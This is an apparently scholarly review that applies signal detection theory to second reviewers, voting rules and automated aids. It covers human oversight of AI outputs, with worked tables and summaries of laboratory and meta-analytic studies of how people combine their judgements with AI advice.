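Reviewers who know that someone else will check the same case may use different thresholds than they would alone. Suppose this leads both members of the either-flags pair to raise their criterion from 0 to 0.75. Each now catches only half of the bad cases, and together they catch 75%, slightly fewer than one neutral reviewer working alone. Their joint d′ is still about 1.80 because their joint false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 13%.

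For 1,000 cases, 50 of them bad, the arrangements compare as follows.

| | Bad cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral reviewer | 11 | 215 |
| Either-flags, both neutral | 3 | 382 |
| Either-flags, both at c = 0.75 | 12.5 | 123 |

An organisation that hired a second reviewer to miss fewer bad cases has gained nothing, although one that mainly wanted fewer false alarms might be pleased. The relaxed pair does worse overall than the neutral pair if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse than the single reviewer only if a miss is more than about 79 times as bad.

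Some relaxation is correct under the either-flags rule. A reviewer's flag changes the outcome only if the other reviewer has passed the case, and that pass is evidence that the case is good. If both errors are equally serious and half the cases are bad, a reviewer with a neutral partner should raise c to 0.82. But the partner may reason the same way. If both move to 0.82, each expecting the other to stay neutral, the pair catches 72% of bad cases. If each correctly anticipates the other's shift, both settle at 0.52 and the pair catches 83%.

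Incentives can push the thresholds further. Reviewers who bear only half the penalty for a shared miss, but the whole penalty for a false alarm, would settle on a threshold of 0.84 even if they anticipated each other perfectly. In *The effect of shared responsibility and competition in perceptual games*, Gopher, Itkin-Webman and colleagues (2000) tested an extension of signal detection theory to such situations and found that pairs adjusted to their incentives only slowly.

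Under the either-flags rule, the pair's hit rate can fall below that of a single neutral reviewer only if both reviewers become less willing to flag. An AI with a fixed neutral threshold has a hit rate of 77% whatever the person does. If the person relies on the AI and moves to a c of 1.5, the pair's hit rate is 82%, compared with 95% if the person stays neutral.

Under the both-flag rule, reviewers are tempted to flag too readily because nothing happens unless the other reviewer agrees. If both move to a c of −0.75, the pair raises a false alarm on 25% of good cases, which is more than a single neutral reviewer would.

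### Leniency that looks like better detection

The opposite mistake is to credit a second reviewer with an improvement that comes from a lower threshold. The neutral either-flags pair catches 95% of bad cases, nearly 18 percentage points more than the 77% that one reviewer catches. But one reviewer who lowers c to −0.5 would catch 89%, with the same 40% false-alarm rate as the pair. So about 12 of the 18 points come from the lower threshold, which doesn't require a second reviewer, and only about 5 come from the second reviewer's evidence.

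In the extreme case, all of the gain comes from leniency. Suppose the second reviewer forms the same impression of every case as the first but has a c of −0.5. The pair's decisions are then the same as the second reviewer's. The hit rate rises from 77% to 89%, but d′ is still 1.5. Auditors would find that the second reviewer caught many bad cases that the first had passed. Counting only these extra catches would not show that d′ is unchanged, so a fair test compares the pair with a single reviewer who has the same false-alarm rate.

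Organisations can also keep a second reviewer's extra catches while removing some of the extra false alarms. One way is arbitration, in which another person with more evidence decides the disputed cases.

### Majority votes

With more than two reviewers, there are rules between the two extremes. Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, analysed groups whose members vote yes or no. The group flags the case if at least k of its m members vote yes. If the members are independent and each has a hit rate of H, the group's hit rate is

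Σ C(m, j) Hʲ (1 − H)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = m

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of m. Replacing H with F gives the group's false-alarm rate. Setting k to 1 extends the either-flags rule to larger groups, and setting k to m requires unanimity, which extends the both-flag rule.

The table shows the formula's results for members with a d′ of 1.5 when half the cases are bad. One member alone is right 77.3% of the time. Requiring only a single flag gives the same figures as requiring unanimity, but with the rates of misses and false alarms swapped.

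| Members | Simple majority | Unanimity, neutral members | Unanimity, best thresholds | Ideal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 63.8% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| 7 | 94.9% | 58.3% | 88.9% | 97.6% |

Under a simple majority, accuracy rises steadily with group size. If the group requires unanimity and its members stay neutral, each new member makes the group less accurate because everyone must vote yes, and a group of seven catches only 17% of bad cases. Members can compensate by voting yes much more readily, with a c of −1.31 in a group of seven. Accuracy then rises with group size, but slowly, and seven members under unanimity still do worse than five under a simple majority. In Sorkin, West and Robinson's experiment, groups of people also did best with a simple majority and worst with unanimity, and some members voted yes more readily as the rule became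 stricter.

In a majority vote of three, the third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. The hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues study uses this fact to save work, by calling in a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree.

A simple majority works best here because the thresholds are neutral and the two errors are equally serious. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* finds that a higher or lower quorum does better in most decision settings. A lower quorum is appropriate when each member recognises fewer than half of the bad cases, which may happen when bad cases are rare and members have adopted strict thresholds.

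Three reviewers with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 1.0 each catch 40% of bad cases and falsely flag 4% of good ones. Under a majority vote, they catch 35%, fewer than any of them would alone. If one flag is enough, they catch 79% with a false-alarm rate of 12%, which is better on both counts than one neutral reviewer. An organisation that changes its voting rule without checking its reviewers' thresholds could easily make its decisions worse.

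### Using an alarm

In many workplaces, the AI answers first, and a person who can also see the evidence makes the final decision. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for settings such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic subsystem alerts a human monitor. In Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent-criterion model, the person uses one threshold when there is an alarm and another when there isn't.

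The model makes precise the advice to use a lower threshold for flagged cases. Let H_A and F_A be the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and let β\* be the likelihood ratio at which the person would flag a case without help. The best thresholds are

after an alarm: β₊ = β\* × F_A / H_A

without an alarm: β₋ = β\* × (1 − F_A) / (1 − H_A)

and dividing the natural logarithm of each by the person's d′ gives the criteria c₊ and c₋. As *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out, the aided hit rate is then an average over the bad cases that the alarm catches and those it misses:

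H = H_A × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − H_A) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

Here Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The aided false-alarm rate has the same form, with F_A in place of H_A and −d′/2 in place of d′/2.

Suppose the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1.5, the alarm's threshold is neutral, half the cases are bad and both errors cost the same. The person's best criterion (c) is −0.82 after an alarm and +0.82 without one. With these criteria, the aided person has a hit rate of 83.5% and a false-alarm rate of 16.5%, for a d′ of 1.95. This beats the either-flags rule because it reduces only the alarm's evidence to a yes or no and keeps the person's impression graded, whereas the either-flags rule reduces both to a yes or no.

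| How the two sources combine | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 1.50 | 77.3% |
| Coin toss when they disagree | 1.50 | 77.3% |
| Either-flags, neutral thresholds | 1.88 | 77.3% |
| Either-flags, best thresholds | 1.83 | 82.0% |
| Person with an alarm, best thresholds | 1.95 | 83.5% |
| Both sources graded | 2.12 | 85.6% |

(The either-flags d′ falls slightly as accuracy rises because a pair's yes-or-no decisions do not follow two equally wide bell curves.)

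How far the person's cutoff shifts depends on how the designers set the alarm. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the example of a slightly lenient alarm with a c of −0.3. The person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm and +0.31 when no alarm sounds. Silence moves the cutoff further than an alarm does, because a lenient alarm misses few bad cases and sounds for many good ones.

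Experimenters often see people shift their thresholds in the direction the model predicts, but Bartlett and McCarley warn that this is weak evidence for the model, because any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce such a shift. For example, someone who follows the coin toss in the table will appear to have a c of −0.75 after an alarm and +0.75 without one, which is almost the ideal shift, but will gain no accuracy. The experimenter can distinguish this person from someone who moves a threshold only by also calculating d′ separately for cases with an alarm. It would be about 0.92 for the person who tosses a coin and 1.5 for the one who moves a threshold.

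### How much a yes-or-no aid can add

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most that an aid of this kind can contribute. They gave the person the best thresholds, then varied the alarm's own threshold until the combined d′ was as high as possible. They found that the results closely fit the formula

d′ ≈ √(d_H² + d_A² − 0.3 d_H d_A)

where d_H is the person's d′ and d_A is the aid's. The last term represents the information lost when the aid gives only a yes or a no. For a person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each, the best combined value is 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid passed on its graded evidence.

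The benefit is much smaller when the person's and the aid's d′ values are unequal. A person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach a combined d′ of only about 2.06, so the aid would do almost as well alone. The formula is an approximation and gives 2.10 for this case. If the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula gives a combined d′ lower than the person's own, which can't happen with the best thresholds.

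These maxima hold when the person's evidence and the aid's are uncorrelated and the person knows how good the aid is. Misjudging the aid's quality can lower accuracy by more than the aid could raise it. The next table shows how accurate a person with a d′ of 1.5, who is right 77.3% of the time alone, is with aids of three qualities. The person chooses the thresholds that would be best if the aid were as accurate as the person believes.

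| Aid's true accuracy | Person believes 60% | Person believes 80% | Person believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 91.2% |

When the aid is about as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone, even if the person misjudges the aid badly. When the aid is much worse, it can add at most 0.8 points, and a person who believes it is 90% accurate loses almost 9 points. When the aid is much better, the person can improve on it by at most 1.2 points, and a person who trusts it too little makes the system 7 points worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should be especially careful to prevent both over-trust and under-trust when the person and the aid differ greatly in d′. In experiments, people tend to give useless aids too much weight and good ones too little, and *Leaving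 money on the table* (2025) reports that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

### Choosing between a lenient and a strict advisor

Sorkin found that when a person can consult only one of two equally skilled advisors with different thresholds, the best choice depends on the person's first impression. The person should consult the lenient advisor if that impression is above their own threshold for flagging, and the strict advisor if it is below.

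Picking the advisor who is more likely to agree works because advice has value only if it can change the decision, even though the choice looks like confirmation bias. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a case has a 75% chance of being bad and will flag anything above 50%. Two advisors each have a d′ of 1.5 and are independent of the reviewer. The lenient advisor has a c of −0.75 and flags 93% of bad cases and 50% of good ones. The strict advisor has a c of +0.75 and flags 50% of bad cases and 7% of good ones.

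| Advisor | Answer | Chance that the case is bad, after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | flag | 85% |
| Lenient | pass | 29% |
| Strict | flag | 96% |
| Strict | pass | 62% |

The reviewer will flag the case whatever the strict advisor answers, so consulting that advisor doesn't help. The lenient advisor will probably flag it too, but a pass from someone who flags almost every bad case is strong evidence that the case is good, and the reviewer should then let it through. The reviewer's decision is right 82% of the time with the lenient advisor, compared with 75% with the strict one or with no advice. A neutral advisor with the same d′ would raise accuracy only to 77%. If the reviewer's first impression were above about 88%, not even a pass from the lenient advisor would change the decision.

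Political scientists reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do well to seek advice biased towards a view they already hold, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy. When an advisor known to favour a proposal warns about it, the warning can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral advisor's warning cannot.

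The strategy depends on the reviewer knowing the advisors' thresholds and taking the surprising answer seriously. A reviewer who consults the lenient advisor and then dismisses the rare pass really is showing confirmation bias. In Sorkin's simulations, the recommended strategy earned the most, always consulting the same advisor earned less, and the reverse strategy earned the least. Most human participants chose advisors as the theory recommends.

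When the advisor is an AI, choosing a cutoff in advance may be unnecessary. Many classifiers calculate a graded score and compare it with a cutoff to produce a yes or no. If the designers show reviewers the score, those with a high first impression can look for an unusually low score, and those with a low first impression can look for an unusually high one.

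## Laboratory experiments with groups and automated aids

Formulas give the best weights and thresholds for a pair or a group, but people may not come close to using them. To test how close people come, researchers need to know each reviewer's d′, the correlation between the reviewers' evidence and the true status of every case, all of which they can set in a laboratory.

### Groups reading gauges

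In *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, Sorkin, Hays and West (2001) compared groups of people with the ideal group. Each member briefly saw nine gauges on a screen, and the group then decided whether a signal was present. A computer drew the gauge readings at random, with a different average on signal trials than on the others. The researchers set the task's difficulty by changing the distance between the two averages, and set ρ, the correlation between members' readings, by making part of the random variation the same for all members. They also varied group size.

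They scored each group by its efficiency, the squared ratio of the group's d′ to the ideal group's. The groups behaved much as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less efficient. Their members still combined judgements well, but they put less effort into reading their own gauges, so their individual judgements were worse.

Suppose members each have a d′ of 1.5 when they try hard, and their noise is independent. An ideal group of three then has a d′ of 2.60, and an ideal group of five has 3.35. If everyone in the group of five tries less hard and their individual d′ falls to 1.2, the group reaches only 2.68, which is barely better than three people who try hard. Its efficiency is 64%, even though it combines the judgements perfectly.

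Discussion changes the effect of a strict voting rule. In the majority-rule experiment of 1998, groups that voted without conferring did worst under unanimity. In later experiments, Sorkin had members vote one after another, hear each other's votes and revise their opinions until the group reached the required level of agreement. All of these groups, including those that had to be unanimous, had a higher d′ than their best member. Requiring unanimity also kept final decisions close to neutral, even when two thirds of a group began with a lenient threshold or with a strict one. The unanimous groups in which the least skilled members spoke first had the highest d′ but needed the most votes to reach a decision.

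Earlier studies had found that groups rarely beat their best member. One likely reason Sorkin's result differed is that each participant had a separate display and so had something new to contribute. Colleagues who all read the same file have much less new information to share.

### Trusting the adviser who agrees

Sorkin's laboratory also tested whether people discount advice that overlaps with their own evidence. A participant judged a display and then received estimates from two simulated advisers, A and B, each about as good at the task as the participant. B's evidence was always independent. The researchers set the correlation between A's evidence and the participant's estimates at 0, 0.4 or 0.7.

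As this correlation rises, A and the participant increasingly duplicate each other's evidence, so both should count for less relative to B. If all three have the same d′, the best weight for A and for the participant is 1/(1 + ρ) times the weight for B. The table shows this for a d′ of 1.5, with signals on half the trials. The last column shows the results if the participant instead follows the majority of the three.

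| ρ between participant and A | Best weight on each of them, if B gets 1 | Accuracy with the best weights | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90.3% | 86.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 85.6% | 77.3% |

As the correlation rose, people gave more weight to their own judgment and to A, when they should have given less. They mostly followed the majority, so they seldom sided with B when both they and A disagreed with it, and their efficiency fell.

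The participants may have erred less than this result suggests. In a related experiment, the researchers estimated a source's weight by correlating its estimates with the participant's decisions. If they did the same here, the method would have inflated A's apparent weight, because participants who rely on their own evidence also tend to agree with a source that resembles it. Following the majority is also sensible for someone who knows only the three yes-or-no answers. In the example, when the participant and A agree against B, they are right 77% of the time if all three are independent, and 60% of the time at a ρ of 0.7. But 60% is a slim margin, so a strong estimate from B should often reverse the decision. The participants' mistake was to follow the majority almost regardless of how strong B's evidence was.

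The related experiment found a smaller bias of the same kind. Each source was a set of simulated team members, and the researchers made the members of some sets agree with one another more than those of others. For example, four independent members, each with a d′ of 1.0, provide as much information as four members, each with a d′ of 1.58, whose impressions correlate at 0.5. People gave slightly more weight to the correlated set, sometimes even when it provided less information.

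Amin and colleagues assume correlation neglect in their model of a physician with an AI. Judging by these experiments, people seem to do at least as badly as the model assumes. However, the participants had to work out the correlation from experience, whereas an organisation that has measured it could tell its reviewers what it is.

### An aid that people use too little

The main loss in groups came from effort, but with automated aids it comes from how people use the aid's answer. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange was more common in an image made of random dots of the two colours. The dominant colour filled 52% of the image on average. The cover story cast participants as geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral with help from a device that tested each sample's chemistry. The device had a d′ of 3, and the researchers told participants that it was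 right 93% of the time. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether the answer was right.

Across three experiments, with 36 people analysed in each, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied the aid's answer on every image. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven strategies for combining a person's judgement with the aid's. A positive number in the table means people did worse than the strategy predicts.

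| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Add both graded impressions with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Add both graded impressions with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the threshold by the best amount after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Either-flags rule | +0.46 |
| Let whoever has the higher d′ decide every case | +0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

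Of the strategies compared, only the coin toss did worse than people. People's performance most closely matched a strategy of siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements, the same rate at which the aid was right. This is a poor strategy because there is no reason to ignore the aid at random in the other 7%. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this strategy to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid.

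Participants did not follow this strategy, however. It would have led them to agree with the aid almost always, and they disagreed far more often. Their average criterion was −0.54 when the aid favoured a signal and +0.60 when it did not, while the optimal values were −1.19 and +1.19. They shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

The data were equally consistent with people keeping their threshold fixed and giving in to the aid on a random share of disagreements. That explanation required the share to vary evenly across people, from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley found implausible. They preferred the explanation that people partially shifted their threshold. Someone with a shifted threshold will overrule the aid mainly when their own impression is strong, whereas someone who gives in at random is as likely to do so on an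 obvious case as on a doubtful one.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people using an automated aid shift their decision threshold or simply defer to the aid. Participants judged numerical readings, in a task that was made easier for some groups and harder for others. The model that fit best was a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their threshold and sometimes defer. Training people in how far to trust an aid may correct their thresholds, but a reviewer who defers at random ignores the evidence in those cases and needs a reason to look at it.

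### Better aids, larger losses

If people adjust too little, they should lose the most when the aid is most accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's d′. Yet people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, because there was little to gain from it, and used the 96% aid very inefficiently.

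A simple calculation reproduces this pattern for a person with a d′ of 1.5, who is right 77.3% of the time alone. In the calculation, the aid's answer moves the person's criterion by 0.57, roughly the average in the dot-image experiments, however good the aid is.

| Aid alone | Person with the best shift | Person who always shifts by 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| 85% | 87.7% | 85.6% |
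| 96% | 96.1% | 89.3% |

With the weakest aid, the person gains nothing but does less than a percentage point worse than with the best shift. With the strongest, the person improves by 12 points but still does almost 7 points worse than the aid alone. This is an extreme case, since real people probably adjust somewhat to an aid's quality.

*Leaving money on the table* supports the same explanation. Its 127 participants worked with and without an aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible, and was furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely on the aid more in both situations, but the participants did not do so enough.

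Participants in some of these studies had little motivation to do well. Bartlett and McCarley paid them a flat 10 Australian dollars. One of their experiments added a score, with five points gained or lost on each image, but people used the aid no better. Lack of information is a less likely explanation for the results, because participants knew the aid's accuracy and received constant feedback. Few people who oversee AI at work have either kind of information.

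Bartlett and McCarley generated the aid's readings from the true colour but otherwise independently of what the participant saw, so the aid's errors and the participant's were uncorrelated (ρ = 0). A real AI is likely to share some of a person's errors. If a person has a d′ of 2 and an aid has a d′ of 3, the person adds nothing when ρ is 0.67, and the best policy is to copy the aid. People who overrule a better aid as often as these participants did would lose even more if the two made similar mistakes.

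### An AI that signals its own errors

An aid can also display its confidence, which should help people decide when to overrule it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This is itself a signal detection problem, with the AI's correct answers as the signals. They describe the separation as a distance s, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. They also use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the AI's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

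The best policy is to take the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than one's own. If the person has the same chance h of being right on every case, and the AI's overall accuracy is a, this policy gives an accuracy of

h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + s)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/s − s/2

and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The first part covers the cases in which the AI is too unsure and the person answers alone. The second covers the cases in which the person takes a confident AI's answer and it is right.

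A less accurate AI can help more than a more accurate one if it signals its errors, as two extreme cases show. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time. If an AI is right 66% of the time but its confidence doesn't indicate when it is wrong, the person can do no better than copy it and be right 66% of the time. If another AI is right only 55% of the time but always signals its errors, the person can copy it when it is right and answer alone on the rest. The person is then right on 55% of cases plus 55% of the remaining 45%, or almost 80%. If the person's own answers are worthless, only the AI's accuracy matters.

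Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of falling dots and picked the most common of four colours. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. The last column of the table gives the formula's accuracy for a person who is right 55% of the time.

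| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

When AIs were equally accurate, people did better with the ones whose confidence tracked their errors more closely. They were also more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided performance. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. It tied with the fourth, which by the formula should have been five points better, but with only 21 to 23 people per AI, that tie may be due to chance.

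People used the AI's confidence here, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored similar information. In two of their three experiments, the aid gave the strength of its evidence as a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and people did no better than with a bare answer. The number was informative, with an AUC of about 0.90 (calculated from the aid's design), as high as that of the third AI in the table. But an aid that is right 93% of the time makes few errors to catch, and for people who already used its plain answers well, the number could have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. An AI that is wrong a third of the time leaves far more room for improvement. People may also find a scale from 0 to 100 easier to read than a number with no obvious maximum.

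More accurate AI systems often also express confidence that better reflects whether their answers are correct. Li and Steyvers calculated both measures for 102 variants of older open language models, such as Llama-2, on a reading comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84. Because the correlation is imperfect, a buyer who compares AI advisers by accuracy alone could still pick the less helpful one.

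### Rare signals

Bartlett and McCarley's images were blue as often as orange, but an overseer may see hundreds of harmless outputs for every harmful one. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

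Signal detection theory predicts a shift in this direction. If the 7% miss rate came from a neutral threshold, d′ was about 3, and someone who wanted only to be right as often as possible should have missed about 23% and 53% in the rarer conditions. People moved their threshold too little by that standard, as they do with aids, but too far for a hospital that most wants to avoid missed cancers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on d′. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data, but the direction of the shift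 is hardly in doubt.

An automated aid might reduce misses by drawing attention to cases that a person would otherwise overlook. Kunar tested this with students who searched for cancers in a set of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Among those 100, the aid marked the cancer correctly in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and gave no mark in 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. Students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct, more when it was in the wrong place and the most when there was no mark.

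Kunar and colleagues had earlier compared such an aid with no aid. A correct mark reduced misses, but misses rose greatly when the aid marked the wrong place or marked nothing. Kunar attributes this rise to over-reliance, but some of it comes from using the aid sensibly, since 26% of marked images in the later experiment contained a cancer, compared with 3% of unmarked ones. Whether the aid reduces misses overall depends on how often it marks cancers correctly and how much the miss rate changes in each case. If it correctly marked 60 of 100 cancers, a 10-point fall in the miss rate on those would offset a rise of up to 15 points on the other 40.

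The timing of the aid also mattered. Nineteen students saw the marks from the start in one session, and in another they could ask for them after giving a first answer.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks shown from the start | 26% | 30% |
| Marks on request | 32% | 17% |

At these rates, people shown the marks from the start would find six more cancers in 1,000 images and raise 117 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra cancer. The overall rates suggest that seeing the marks from the start made people more lenient. Kunar's analysis, which calculates c separately for correct, wrong and absent marks, ranks the conditions' leniency in the opposite order, so it is safer to rely on the error rates.

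Students asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and about equally often whether or not there was a cancer. The optional marks therefore helped little, because students did not know when they needed them. In another experiment with 20 students, Kunar always showed the marks after the first answer. This led to fewer misses than showing them from the start, especially when the mark was in the wrong place, and did not increase false alarms. However, people may put less effort into the first look if they know that the aid will follow. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people searched less of the image in this situation.

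A second person also helps with rare targets, but the reason depends on whether the two people search together. Kunar and colleagues found that two people who searched a mammogram together got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. When two people searched separately, the gain came from a more lenient joint threshold, much as the either-flags rule would predict.

In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett asked participants to judge whether a bar was short or long. To help them, one display showed the threshold as a line halfway between the two average lengths. Both the line and an automated aid raised d′, but the aid slowed people down. The halfway line suits only tasks where short and long bars are equally common, so a designer would have to move it when targets are rare.

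Feedback may make people miss more rare targets in the laboratory than they would elsewhere. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold for reporting a target rose considerably more in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, almost all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers at work often learn of their mistakes much later or never, so their thresholds may shift less.

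Experienced radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare, even without laboratory feedback. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to Kunar. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed far fewer.

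*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the shift is hard to undo, but feedback can also make people more willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with frequent targets and feedback between long blocks with rare targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report a target during the short blocks, and remained so when targets became rare again.

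## Re-analyses of human and AI judgements on the same cases

The aids in these laboratory studies were mostly simulations whose error rates the experimenters had chosen. Real AI systems make errors that nobody planned, often on cases that people also find hard. Many researchers have tested people alone, a real AI alone and the two together. Others have since pooled the results or recombined the individual answers to see how well different arrangements of people and AI would have performed.

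### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. A positive g means people working with an AI did better than the comparison.

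| People with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone than they did together. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, may be an exception, but there were only 34 such results and their average effect did not differ reliably from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

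The last two rows of the table matter most for oversight. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On bird pictures, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People with the AI got about two thirds of the possible gain over working alone on the birds, but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews.

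Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, because people who mostly keep their own answers end up about as accurate as they were alone. If they were already more accurate than the AI, any useful advice makes them more accurate than either alone, but if they were much less accurate, they may remain below the AI even when they use its advice well. Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap" in their seven clinical case studies, in which a large AI advantage could erode people's attempts to correct the AI.

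Later evidence is broadly consistent with the 2024 review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have been a sign that human–AI teams were improving. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found results similar to the review's overall results in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The −0.35 estimate comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Its confidence interval overlaps the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown or shrunk.

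AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, with small checks by the researchers and by an AI from a different family. The paper found that human-AI teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This may be a useful lead, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

A human-AI team's average score doesn't show why the team underperformed. The person may have been unable to recognise the AI's errors, or may have given the AI's answers too little weight. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need individual answers from people and an AI on the same cases.

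### A less accurate partner with different errors

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for each category. A computer then combined the human and AI answers, so no person had to decide when to trust the AI.

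Their model assumes that people and machines form a hidden score for each category, and that the true category tends to score higher. It infers these scores from the person's answer and confidence and from the machine's probabilities. It uses photographs with known labels to estimate how reliable each source is and how strongly their scores correlate, then calculates the most probable label for each new photograph.

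The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the model, a pair's accuracy depends on the same expression as in the two-reviewer formula, so we can use that formula to calculate how this difference affects accuracy. If a person has a d′ of 2.0, adding an equally good second person raises it to 2.17. Adding a machine with a d′ of 1.6 raises it to 2.18, because the machine's errors overlap less with the person's.

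The experiment confirmed that a less accurate partner can be more useful. Adding a machine to a person sometimes helped more than adding a second person, even when the machine was less accurate than either person. Similarly, adding a person to a machine sometimes helped more than adding a second machine, even when both machines were more accurate than the person. But the person and machine had to be fairly close in accuracy, and with the weakest classifier the mixed pair did not always beat two people.

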